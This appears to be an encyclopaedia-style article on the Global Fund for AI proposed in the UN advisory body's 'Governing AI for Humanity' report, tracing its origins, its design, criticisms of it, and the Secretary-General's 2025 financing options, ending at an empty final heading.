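# The Global Fund for AI proposed in the UN report "Governing AI for Humanity"

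## The AI divide and the interim report of December 2023

The Global Fund for AI is a proposed international fund that would collect money and donated resources, such as computing time and data sets, to help poorer countries build and use artificial intelligence. The proposal comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that advised the UN Secretary-General. The fund aims to "put a floor under the AI divide", which means giving all countries a minimum of resources without promising that they will catch up with the leaders.

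Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a roadmap for digital cooperation, and convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023. In a later video message, which appears in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he said he did so because AI carried risks, including to human rights, and a small group of countries and companies held most of the power over it. The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres chose them from more than 2,000 nominations. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation, and James Manyika, a Google executive.

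The members had a one-year mandate to analyse options for governing AI internationally, deliver a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by the end of August 2024, and consider whether the world needed a new AI agency. They decided against recommending an agency for the time being and proposed seven lighter measures, including the fund.

The 39 members of the Advisory Body all served in a personal capacity, so the officials and company executives among them did not commit their governments or companies to anything. The final report records a majority consensus, and according to its opening page, members need not endorse every point in it. The recommendation for a global fund for AI is therefore the view of most of the 39 members, although people sometimes attribute it to "the UN". The report does not bind any government, and it came with no pledge of money for the fund.

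### Talent, compute and data

The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build, adapt and use AI and those that lack the means. The Advisory Body traced it to three "enablers": talent, compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models) and data.

The interim report puts talent first. Not every society needs computer scientists who can build a model from scratch, but a health ministry that buys or borrows a diagnostic system needs people who understand what the system can do and where it fails. Many countries train such people and then lose them to better-paid jobs abroad.

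Compute is the expensive part of developing AI. Most developers rent it from the large cloud companies, and the Advisory Body knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model. Owning the graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models) would have cost many times less. Some existing machines sit idle between peaks in demand or go out of date before anyone has made full use of them.

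The members worried most about data that nobody has collected. About half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, one in Europe, one in Asia and the rest in North America. A model trained on those records has little information about patients elsewhere. Similarly, a useful crop model needs local records of climate, soil and how people manage their fields, and in many places those records do not exist.

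The crop model also shows why each enabler is of little use without the other two. The soil records can't be used without a computer to train the model on and someone to train it. A donated cluster with no engineers and no local data costs money to run and produces little, and the Advisory Body wrote that compute alone is "of no value". Engineers who know AI but not farming tend to build systems that work on a computer but fail on real farms. All three enablers also depend on reliable electricity and internet access, which the Advisory Body treated as a prerequisite and left to other calls for investment.

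Little of the money for socially useful AI reaches developing countries. The Advisory Body cited a McKinsey analysis of grants, mostly from American foundations, for AI projects serving the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members adopted for 2030. Between 2018 and 2023, only 10 per cent of those grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. The share of private capital was higher, at 25 per cent, but most of that went to Chinese companies, and the other developing countries in the sample received 3 per cent.

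### The claim about the top 100 clusters

In its final report, the Advisory Body wrote that none of the top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country. It based this claim on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed on a standard mathematical test. It acknowledged in a footnote that the ranking is only a proxy, because most of the machines on it have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI.

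The sentence is hard to reconcile with the list it cites. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) lists China's Sunway TaihuLight in 24th place, with a speed of 93 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). The machine dates from 2016, and newer, faster computers push old ones down the ranking, so it will have ranked higher in 2024. One can defend the sentence only by arguing that China is not a developing country or that a 2016 machine without GPUs cannot train large models. The first argument is awkward because the McKinsey analysis that the Advisory Body quotes counts China among developing countries. The second is reasonable, but applying it consistently would have removed most of the list, and the footnote suggests that nobody did this.

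Brazil is a clearer case, because few people would dispute that it is a developing country. Balci lists the oil company Petrobras's Harpia in 36th place, with 56.6 petaflops. Harpia joined the ranking after the final report came out, so it doesn't disprove the claim as made in 2024, but the claim is no longer true. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a system needed 21.85 petaflops to enter the top 100 in June 2026, less than half of what Harpia has.

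China has since taken first place with LineShine, which entered the June 2026 list at 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), ahead of the American El Capitan (*China's LineShine Tops TOP500, Becomes World's Fastest Supercomputer*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). The top ten was unchanged in the next list, published on 16 November (TOP500, 2026). The footnote is also out of date. The Next Platform (2025) found that by November 2025 more than half of the 500 machines had GPUs or similar accelerators, and that these supplied 86 per cent of the list's total performance.

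Still, the imbalance that the sentence summarized so badly is real. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists 162 systems in the United States, about 154 in Europe, 44 in Japan and 30 in China. That leaves roughly 110 for all other countries, including South Korea, Canada and Australia. The Advisory Body's less quoted finding that only one African country had a machine among the top 300 shows the imbalance better and avoids any argument over China. A machine's location is also a poor guide to who can use it. A Brazilian university gains nothing from Harpia unless Petrobras lets the university's researchers use it.

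The Advisory Body's other evidence was a survey of experts, which the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran from 9 to 21 August 2024. The office invited over 1,000 people, and 121 replied. It asked only the 78 who reported specific knowledge of lower-middle- and lower-income countries to rate thirteen possible barriers from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), and about 70 people rated each one. Poorer technological and communications infrastructure had the highest average rating, at 4.46, followed by access to compute at 4.44. Training people to develop new models and keeping them in the country were close behind. Lack of international governance and standards, the barrier closest to the Advisory Body's own mandate, had the lowest average, at 3.71.

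I would not build much on the order, and neither the sample nor the scores invite it.

The invitees came from the networks of the Advisory Body and the envoy's office, and they rated every obstacle at 3.7 or above, so the 0.02 gap between first and second place is not meaningful. Because the survey closed only ten days before the final report was due, it is very unlikely to have given the members the idea of a fund, though it may have reassured them about one.

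### The interim report

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after Guterres convened it. The members identified the work that had to be done internationally and left the choice of institutions for later. They first set out five guiding principles: govern AI inclusively, govern it in the public interest, develop data governance alongside AI governance, work through a universal network of governments and other parties, and anchor AI governance in the UN Charter, human rights law and the SDGs. The inclusion principle comes closest to an argument for a fund. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) says that everyone, including people in the global South, should be able to "access and meaningfully use AI tools".

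Seven functions followed, in rising order of institutional "hardness", or roughly how much authority an institution would need to carry them out:

1. scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus;
2. making national approaches compatible and aligning them with international norms;
3. mediating between standards, safety rules and risk management frameworks;
4. easing the development and use of AI, including liability rules and cross-border training and testing of models;
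5. international collaboration on data, compute and talent for the SDGs;
6. reporting and peer review;
7. setting norms and holding parties to them.

The fund grew out of the fifth function, which covered developing talent, providing access to compute, building good data sets and sharing models responsibly, all to advance the SDGs. The members reasoned that a few companies in even fewer states held most of the world's data, computing power and talent. Other countries could not easily buy these resources, so the members looked to sharing. They judged this function harder to organise than common standards but easier than monitoring.

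The interim report does not specify who would pay for this function. None of its seven functions is a fund, and the United Nations press release that launched it mentions neither a fund nor any other source of money. The nearest thing to a model was CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. The advisory body's members thought that CERN offered useful lessons. In the final report they adapted the idea to a "distributed-CERN", with computing centres in many regions, because AI work, unlike particle physics, does not need to be centred on one large machine. Both versions used CERN as an example of sharing facilities and expertise, but left open who would pay for a country with nothing to contribute.

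### From a function to a fund

The UN took comments on the interim report until 31 March 2024. The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions of single subjects that drew more than 500 participants. The subjects included education, agriculture, health, faith and the future of work. One session, on 13 May, covered data. No session had compute or finance in its title, though the experts may have discussed how to pay for capacity in poorer countries in other sessions.

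Respondents largely accepted the seven functions. Their sharpest complaint about substance was that the interim report treated data too thinly. They said it had not explained how companies threatened people's rights and concentrated economic power by gathering training data across borders without disclosing what they gathered. Academics wanted data governance addressed soon. Civil society and international organisations asked for non-exclusive access to training data, so that smaller developers could compete. Others pressed the members on how they would act on their support for inclusion.

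Many of those consulted also wanted detailed strategies for pooling the world's resources to build capacity. But the members found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and heard that the harder functions would need treaties first. A fund suited both findings because it could take contributions from any willing donor, including companies, and could start small without asking states to give up any authority.

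The members also looked for an existing fund that could do the job and concluded that none had the scale and mandate. The final report lists the lack of a dedicated fund for AI capacity-building as a separate gap. It divides most of the fifth function among three recommendations: a capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres to provide training and compute, a global AI data framework to set shared rules for training data, and the Global Fund for AI to pay for what countries could not obtain by other means.

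## What the September 2024 report recommended

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report on 19 September 2024. The fifth of the report's seven recommendations was to create a Global Fund for AI. An independent board would run the fund, and the work it paid for would have to serve the Sustainable Development Goals.

### The floor and the three purposes

The members used the phrase "floor under the AI divide" to mean that countries in different regions should have enough capacity to understand what AI could do for their development, adapt and build models for local needs, and join international projects. A shared regional centre could meet this goal, so countries would not necessarily get their own machines.

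The members did not promise access to advanced compute, because they wrote that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get enough of it and that more compute may not always be the answer. They hoped to make better use of existing supercomputers, but this is difficult because different kinds of hardware have to work together and urgent jobs such as weather forecasts must keep their priority.

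The first of the fund's three purposes was to give countries access to the enablers. The second was political. The members expected countries that built AI capacity together to form "habits of cooperation" that would soften their rivalry. They gave no evidence for this, and the fund would itself depend on some cooperation between countries. In the same passage, they admitted that geopolitical competition was already working against scientific collaboration.

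The third purpose was to give countries with different regulations a reason to write common templates for governing data, models and applications. For example, two countries with different privacy laws may see no need for a shared contract on health records until they want to train a model on both countries' records and someone offers to fund the training.

The members defended the fund on grounds of both fairness and self-interest. They compared it to climate finance, where poorer countries need help to join an effort that benefits everyone. The comparison is loose, because a country that cannot pay to cut its emissions harms all the others, whereas a country without AI mostly harms itself. They argued more convincingly that rich economies would gain from a larger digital economy and from more skilled people and data moving across borders, though they did not try to estimate that gain.

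### Money, donations and the board

The fund would accept in-kind contributions as well as money. Companies could donate training programmes, staff time, compute, models or curated data sets, which the fund would offer below the market price.

Donations of this kind suit technology companies because an idle hour on a cluster costs its owner little but may be worth a lot to a university. In-kind donations are harder to account for than cash, because a company can value that hour at its list price even if nobody would have bought it. The members recognised that mixing money and in-kind donations called for independent oversight, but they did not propose a way to value the donations.

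The final report estimates the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. This estimate appears in a box before the paragraphs on the fund, which do not give the fund's size. The Advisory Body called the figures indicative and showed no calculation. It noted that the amount was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023.

This was far more than UN funds usually raise, as the same box shows. The Joint SDG Fund, which pays UN agencies for work on all 17 goals, received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023, roughly a sixth of the lower estimate. Companies had given it $83,155 since 2017, with nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. The fund's digital stream had paid for one project, worth $250,000. AI companies may have stronger motives to give, since a team that learns on a company's cloud may later become a customer. But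 the Joint SDG Fund, the closest UN precedent, offered little reason to count on them.

The board would include members from governments, the private sector, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. Scientific advice could come from the international scientific panel on AI, which the Advisory Body proposed in its first recommendation. The Advisory Body wanted the board to be neutral enough for rivals to trust it with shared data and models. It did not reserve seats for the countries that would receive support, or say whether a company that donated compute could also vote on who got it.

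### What the fund would pay for

Recommendation 5 lists five main uses:

1. **Shared computing** for training and fine-tuning models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new data. The computing time would go to developers whose countries lack both the machines and the means to obtain them.
2. **Sandboxes and testing tools.** A sandbox is a closed environment in which developers can try out a system before anyone relies on it.
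3. **Governance and safety tools** that work in any country. One possibility was a ready-made set of security and safety tests, which would save small developers from having to design their own.
4. **Data sets**, and research into how to combine data and models for development projects.
5. **A repository** of models and curated data sets for the SDGs.

The Advisory Body's example combines most of these. A "relatively modest" fund would set up a minimum of shared compute, enough to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their local language. Developers would also get a sandbox where they could use their own local data to fine-tune open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They would book time on the machines and pay a reasonable fee towards maintenance and running costs. The fund would also pay for high-quality data sets that companies have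 no commercial reason to create, and for research into subjects such as linking computers at different sites.

The fees matter because a single grant can buy a cluster, but someone has to pay for its electricity and repairs every year. If the fees are too high, the people the cluster is meant for cannot afford to use it. The members did not say who would pay the running costs that the fees don't cover.

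One company in the global South spent $70 million on a three-month training run, which shows why the members concentrated on smaller models. Five such runs would use the fund's whole annual budget at the lower estimate, and 14 would use nearly all of it at the upper estimate, leaving little or nothing for data or teaching.

Later research supports this choice. In *Financing the AI Triad*, a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) put the cost of training a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while efficiency gains have made existing models easier to fine-tune and run. They concluded that countries can make real progress by adapting foreign models to local languages and needs. But this approach depends on whoever trained the original model. If the companies and laboratories that now release open models stop doing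 so, a fund built around fine-tuning will have only old models to work with.

### How one project would use the three proposals

The fund is meant to work with the capacity development network (Recommendation 4) and the global AI data framework (Recommendation 6). The network would ideally have one or two centres in each region, and the framework would include template agreements for sharing data. A team at an agricultural college in northern Ghana, for example, might use all three to build a model that answers farmers' questions in Dagbani, a local language.

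The team first needs recordings of farmers' questions, harvest records from villages, and perhaps weather records from a neighbouring country. Under the data framework, farmers could put their records into a data trust and keep their legal rights. Trustees would control who uses the records, on terms the farmers set. For the weather records, the team could use a model agreement instead of negotiating a contract from scratch. Ghana's data protection law would still apply, because the members wanted the framework to produce model contracts and technical arrangements without creating new data rights. They suggested that an agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law start the process. The fund and the network could both help pay for storing and analysing the data in the trust.

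The team then goes to the nearest centre in the network for computing time and training. The computer might be in another country, since the members wanted to link machines across regions and let researchers share time on them. They also wanted the centres to teach people to work across fields, so the college's agronomists would learn about AI alongside its programmers. The team could test the model in a sandbox, and one of its members might win a fellowship at a university or technology company. The report's members hoped that existing projects, such as Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network, would help start the network.

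The fund would pay the network for its part, and might also pay the college to make the recordings. The members gave the fund its own capacity to monitor results, so it would then check whether the model had helped any farmers. The finished model and data could go into the repository, where a team working on a related language could build on them.

Recommendation 5 mentions compute for training and fine-tuning models but not for running them. Every answer the model gives a farmer uses computing power, so if the service is popular, running it could cost more than fine-tuning it. Recommendation 4 does cover compute for "applying" models, so the network might help, but it is unclear who would pay once the project ends. Both recommendations also offer compute, sandboxes and data, so the college couldn't tell whether to apply to the fund or the network.

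The proposed AI office in the UN Secretariat (Recommendation 7) would connect these efforts. It would support the network as part of its normal work but help the fund only "to the extent required", which fits with an independent board. But "Governing AI for Humanity" also lists among the office's first-year tasks defining the fund's vision, governance structure and way of operating, and publishing an annual list of priority areas for investment. These tasks would give the office considerable influence over the fund, whoever sat on the board.

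### Lessons from CERN, Gavi and other funds

The Advisory Body wanted the fund to learn from four existing institutions and from commercial platforms that rent out computing time. It named them all in one short paragraph and mostly didn't say what the lessons were.

The members grouped CERN, already a model in their interim report, with Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, as examples of pooled research and development. This is an odd way to classify Gavi, which MOPAN, a network that assesses international organisations, describes as a public-private partnership, founded in 2000, that supplies affordable vaccines and helps countries strengthen primary health care. Gavi's board is more relevant to the AI fund than its research. The board has 18 seats for representatives of institutions and constituencies, nine for independent individuals and one for Gavi's chief executive. This mix is close to what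 the members had in mind, except that they did not mention independent seats.

The members did not address whether seats should depend on money, as some do at Gavi. Five seats on Gavi's board are for donor countries, which divide them according to how much each has committed. The United States lost its seat after failing to make a pledge, according to the Devex news story *Scoop*. If the AI fund followed the same rule and counted in-kind contributions at list price, a large cloud company could earn a seat with computing time that cost it little to provide.

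The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, works through national committees in which governments, civil society and community groups plan and monitor programmes. An AI fund could use similar committees to set priorities, such as whether a farming model matters more to a country than a medical one.

The Complex Risk Analytics Fund is the least known of the four and probably the closest to the AI fund in what it pays for. The United Nations and its partners launched it in 2021 to provide data for anticipating, preventing and responding to crises. It mainly pays for data, although the Advisory Body described it as pooling data. According to CRAF'd (2026), the fund's annual report, it helps finance data, analysis and digital tools, and in 2025 it connected more than 180 partners, with over $46 million committed. The fund shows that donors will pay for data as a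 public good, although on a much smaller scale than the AI fund would need.

### Criticism of the proposal

A week after the report's publication, Scott Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, responded in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”* (Timcke, 2024). He argued that the Advisory Body had drawn attention away from the physical basis of AI: where the data centres are, which laws govern them and who controls them. He acknowledged the proposed fund but saw no concerted effort to direct investment to the global South. He also thought the Advisory Body had given concentrated power less prominence than in its interim report.

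"Governing AI for Humanity" said that giving more people access to the infrastructure for developing and testing models would help to address concerns about a handful of technology companies holding disproportionate power. This is true if the fund pays for public or regional computing centres, but much less convincing if those same companies donate the compute, because a team that builds its model on a donor's cloud can lose access if the donor withdraws it. The report allowed for both kinds of support and set no limit on donated compute. It explicitly called for the proposed data framework to be designed to prevent capture by commercial interests, but did not repeat this for the fund.

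Velasco and colleagues later supported this concern with the example of Gavi, where, they wrote, pharmaceutical companies with seats on the board kept pricing data opaque. They warned that large technology firms could dominate an AI fund in the same way. Their remedies include independent review of proposals, a 20 per cent limit on any contributor's share of the votes and a 25 per cent cap on any one vendor of compute. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tested these lessons on AI funding. Still, the voting limit would be easier to write into a fund's founding rules than to add later, once large donors had a say in changing them.

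Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members during their work, raised a different objection in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). It argued that the UN should build the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before making AI easier to obtain. The members preferred to do everything at once, and proposed to offer training and computing with safety testing built in. Their approach seems reasonable for small models in farming or education, because the risks are fairly low and waiting for agreed standards could take years. Global Partners Digital also feared that the recommendations as a whole would produce another initiative with too little support to have much effect. This was the more serious worry for a fund that relied on voluntary contributions.

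### What the members left open

The Advisory Body did not name an organisation to host the fund or specify its legal form. It estimated the need but gave no fundraising target, and did not suggest how to divide contributions between governments and companies. It hoped that the fund would pay for its first projects within six months of "establishment", but set no date for establishing it.

"Governing AI for Humanity" also set no rules for choosing recipients. The fund would support those who could not get the enablers by other means, which might include a government, a university or a start-up. The report did not specify whether a poor country with few engineers should come before a middle-income country that could use the money sooner. Putting the poor country first would better fit the idea of a floor, but results would come more slowly.

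Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate. Governments had shown little interest in an expensive new agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, so the members limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. A fund with a headquarters, a large staff and a billion-dollar target would have faced similar resistance. The members left room for something larger later, and suggested that states wanting a more permanent way to share AI resources could look to CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the meantime, governments could welcome the fund without committing to pay for it, and donors had nowhere to send money.

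## The Secretary-General's financing plan of July 2025

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its recommendation, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation ranging from internet access to AI. They did not create the fund, but in paragraph 63 they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. The options had to take the recommendation for a global fund into account and complement the UN's existing funding mechanisms. He was to submit them during the General Assembly's 79th session, which ended in September 2025. The International Telecommunication Union reproduces the paragraph in the United Nations' *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*.

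The governments' request was much weaker than Recommendation 5. The Advisory Body wanted a fund with an independent board, while governments asked for a list of funding options, from which they could later choose several or none. The word "voluntary" also ruled out a compulsory levy.

### How the fund dropped out of the compact

Ambassadors Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden led the negotiations on the compact, and their first draft went further than the final text. This zero draft of 1 April 2024, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), asked the Secretary-General to establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies under his own authority. The fund would open in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions. Diplomats were therefore already discussing a fund more than five months before the Advisory Body recommended one.

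Many of them disliked the idea of new institutions. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-generated transcript of the 5 April session, the United Kingdom asked for "compelling evidence" that new funds were necessary. Canada was "deeply concerned" about the number of new bodies and funds and the contributions they would require. The European Union asked what the new structures would add and cost, and Japan pointed to the UN's shortage of cash.

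These countries would probably have had to pay, so their caution is unsurprising. But Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries at the UN, also wanted any new mechanisms to fill real gaps, and it mentioned their effect on the budget. Costa Rica welcomed the fund. Australia and Canada did not want to pre-empt the Advisory Body's final report.

The first revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Rev.1*, from May, kept both the fund and the $100 million. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Rev 2*, from 26 June, still included a fund but gave no amount. By 11 July, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) had dropped the fund, and governments would instead "invite" the Secretary-General to develop financing options.

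Milambo and Eneström put the July draft through a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. The blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reports that the European Union, the G77, the United States and others objected. It is unclear whether any of them objected to the paragraph on AI financing, because the later talks were less open and the July draft became public only through a leak. The statements from April are the best available evidence of why governments weakened the proposal.

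The adopted text restored a reference to the fund. Alison Gillwald, the executive director of Research ICT Africa, told TechCentral that South Africa and other countries had held out for a solidarity fund for AI, which probably explains the change. She objected that similar funds for infrastructure and digital inequality had disappeared, so the compact would favour people who were already connected. She also said the AI fund had survived, but this was too generous, since governments had agreed only to look at options.

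### Five tiers of AI maturity

Guterres responded with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a 20-page report dated 2 July 2025. The United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* lists five accompanying reference documents, including a summary of the consultations and a set of case studies. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the compact's request, marks the task as completed. The task required only that the report be submitted, not that any funding be provided.

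Guterres sorted countries into five tiers and argued that each stage needs a different kind of money:

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable electricity and internet, few specialists, usually no national AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute in universities or government, with pilot projects in fields such as health and farming | Domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy |
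| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized computing centres, new start-ups and a strategy in operation | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, stable electricity and national computing platforms | A similar mix, with more private investment |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies and laboratories that train large models | Mostly private shares and loans |

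The tiers have no numerical thresholds, and the report does not assign countries to them. Guterres expected the lowest two tiers to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. The UN counts 92 members in these three groups.

To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which is a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and international cooperation. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Guterres also changed the Advisory Body's terminology, calling skills, compute, data and models "foundations" and reserving "enablers" for the strategy and the cooperation.

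The minimum is supposed to be similar in size in every country, at least at first. This is plausible for a national AI centre with a small cluster and a few dozen staff, which might cost about as much in a small country as in a large one. It is less plausible for digital literacy, because teaching 100 million people costs more than teaching one million. Guterres did not estimate what the minimum would cost in any country.

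Private investors avoid the lowest tiers because the expected return does not make up for the risk. An investor who builds a data centre in a tier 0 country may have to pay for backup power, recruit engineers from abroad and wait years for enough paying customers. The same investor can build in a country that already has reliable power, engineers and customers. Guterres therefore recommended a small amount of local compute, supplemented by compute rented from cloud companies, which costs less at the start.

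But renting has a drawback. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025), a brief from the think tank network that advises the G20, warned that spending everything on the largest cloud companies would leave little for local ones. A fund could avoid this by reserving part of each grant for training and local data, but Guterres did not propose this.

### The $60 billion Africa fund

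Guterres had to explain why a new fund was needed when others were announcing much larger sums. In early 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment programme.

He gave two reasons for not relying on such announcements. Several did not identify where the money would come from, and most of the money was for particular countries or regions. Even if the Africa fund reached all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, just over half of the 92, might still get nothing from recent announcements. Ten of those 48 are among the least developed countries.

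The current status of the Africa fund is unclear. The summit's resolution did not oblige anyone to pay, and Guterres's report identifies no contributors. The $60 billion is best treated as an ambition, not as money that reduces what African countries still need.

He also worried that many separate funds would duplicate each other's administration, compete for donors and pay for pilot projects that nobody expanded. Adding another fund could make this worse, which is partly why he proposed a way to coordinate them.

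### The redesigned fund

The new version of the Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, and some of them continue towards tier 2.

The plan's annual range, from $250 million ($1 billion over four years) to $1.5 billion ($3 billion over two years), overlaps with the Advisory Body's estimate of $350 million to $1 billion a year. The earlier estimate also included donated computing time and other gifts, which Guterres moved out of the fund.

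If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 vulnerable states, each would get about $33 million. If it divided $1 billion, each would get about $11 million. Over four years, the larger share would give each country roughly $8 million a year for computers, electricity, data and staff. That could pay for a modest national centre, but $33 million is less than half of what the company in the Advisory Body's example spent on a single training run. Guterres planned to begin with a group of countries, so each of them might get more, but the others would have to wait, and the fund might never raise the money for them.

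A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and other parties would guide the fund's operations. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. Guterres did not name the organisation that would administer the money.

The committee would include representatives of the countries receiving support, for whom the Advisory Body had not reserved seats. Civil society would have a smaller role than the Advisory Body had proposed, which was a place on the board. Guterres wanted to avoid an "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but he set no limit on how many seats or votes corporate donors could hold.

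The Secretary-General wanted the fund to publish contributions and decisions, but to report its spending only as a total. Outsiders might then know which projects the fund had approved but be unable to check how much it spent on each.

The fund would also be temporary, with benchmarks and an exit strategy for when it had met its goals. A time limit may reassure governments that dislike permanent institutions. But according to Guterres, private loans and investment are extremely hard to get in both tier 0 and tier 1, so a country could pass the fund's test and lose its grants before investors were ready to replace them. He expected development banks to fill the gap, but this would work only if they were willing to lend for AI and the country could afford to borrow.

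### Ways to raise the money

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money through ordinary voluntary contributions. Guterres added several less conventional sources.

**Technology transactions.** A group of large technology platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At 0.01 per cent, raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion of transactions, roughly a year's output of the US economy. At 0.05 per cent, it would require $6 trillion. If the money were collected over four years, the platforms would need $7.5 trillion or $1.5 trillion of transactions a year, depending on the rate. Guterres did not say which transactions would count or name a company that had agreed to take part.

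The Secretary-General's main precedent was the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, an agency that helps poorer countries obtain medicines. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, reaching $3 billion would take about 23 years. The charge is also a tax, which 13 countries applied as of 2009, according to the encyclopaedia article *Innovative financing*. An airline cannot opt out of a tax even if its competitors pay less, whereas a technology company could stop donating whenever it liked. The precedent is evidence that small charges add up, but it is little evidence of whether companies would pay them voluntarily.

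**Digital assets.** Cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchain services could make similar small donations. Guterres suggested no rate and did not estimate the proceeds. He thought the idea appropriate because many blockchain services, like AI, use a lot of computing power, but that similarity gives an exchange little reason to donate.

A development bank could lend to a country alongside a grant from the fund. For example, a $20 million grant for training might accompany a $40 million loan for a data centre. The loan would not add to the fund's own money. The country would have $60 million to spend, but it would have to repay the $40 million with interest, so a loan suits a project that will earn money better than one that teaches civil servants.

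AI development bonds would let the fund spend future donations now. The model is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, investors buy them, and Gavi receives the proceeds at once. The donors' later payments repay the investors. The facility nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The older Devex article *The intersection of innovative financing and global health* gives early totals of $5.9 billion in pledges and $2.6 billion in bonds.

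Bonds make donors' future payments available sooner but do not add to them. Suppose donors promise $100 million a year for 15 years, or $1.5 billion in total. If investors want 4 per cent interest, bonds backed by those promises would raise about $1.1 billion today, and the remaining $400 million or so would go to interest. This can be worthwhile for vaccines, since a child vaccinated now is protected for years. It is riskier for AI chips, which may be out of date long before the donors finish paying for them.

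The vaccine bonds depend on donors being legally obliged to pay, because investors would not lend against a promise that a donor could withdraw. A government can sign such a pledge voluntarily, so the bonds are compatible with the compact. But a government that signed would be bound for a decade or more, and several governments had resisted even a $100 million fund that required no binding commitments.

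In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of a country's debt, and the country spends money on an agreed purpose in return. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria runs a debt swap programme called Debt2Health. The Joep Lange Institute's *Debt2Health and lessons learned* (2024) describes a swap in which Spain cancelled €24.1 million of Cameroon's debt and Cameroon put €9.3 million into its own health programmes. The money paid for HIV treatment for another 30,000 people.

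Cameroon gained in two ways, because it spent less than half of what it had owed and spent that money at home. Guterres instead described countries making investments "equivalent" to the debt cancelled. If that means the full amount, a country would keep the money at home but have no more left for other purposes than if it had repaid the debt, so the "immediate fiscal relief" he promised would be small. A country that had been unlikely to repay its debt might even be worse off.

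Swaps also raise large sums slowly. According to The Global Fund's *Innovative Finance*, 14 Debt2Health deals have produced $330 million for health programmes, an average of about $24 million each. That amount is useful for one country and not far below an equal share of the proposed AI fund, but raising $3 billion would take about 127 deals of that size. *Sovereign Debt Swaps* (2026), by the G-24 group of developing countries, studied swaps in Ecuador, Gabon, Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire and found that recent deals tend to focus on specific projects. A national AI centre would fit this pattern better than a general plan to improve skills.

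Guterres's last option was to use grants to reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies. He acknowledged that this would probably work only after a country had reached the minimum capacity, so it cannot pay for building that capacity.

Research on health financing gives further reason for caution. In *The devil's in the detail*, Tacheva and colleagues (2025) found evidence of design flaws, poor transparency and private profiteering in innovative financing for pandemic prevention and response, and doubted that it could be a "silver bullet". Guterres's options have similar weaknesses. Those that would raise substantial sums depend on binding promises or new debt, and the purely voluntary ones have no committed donors.

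### Ways to pay it out

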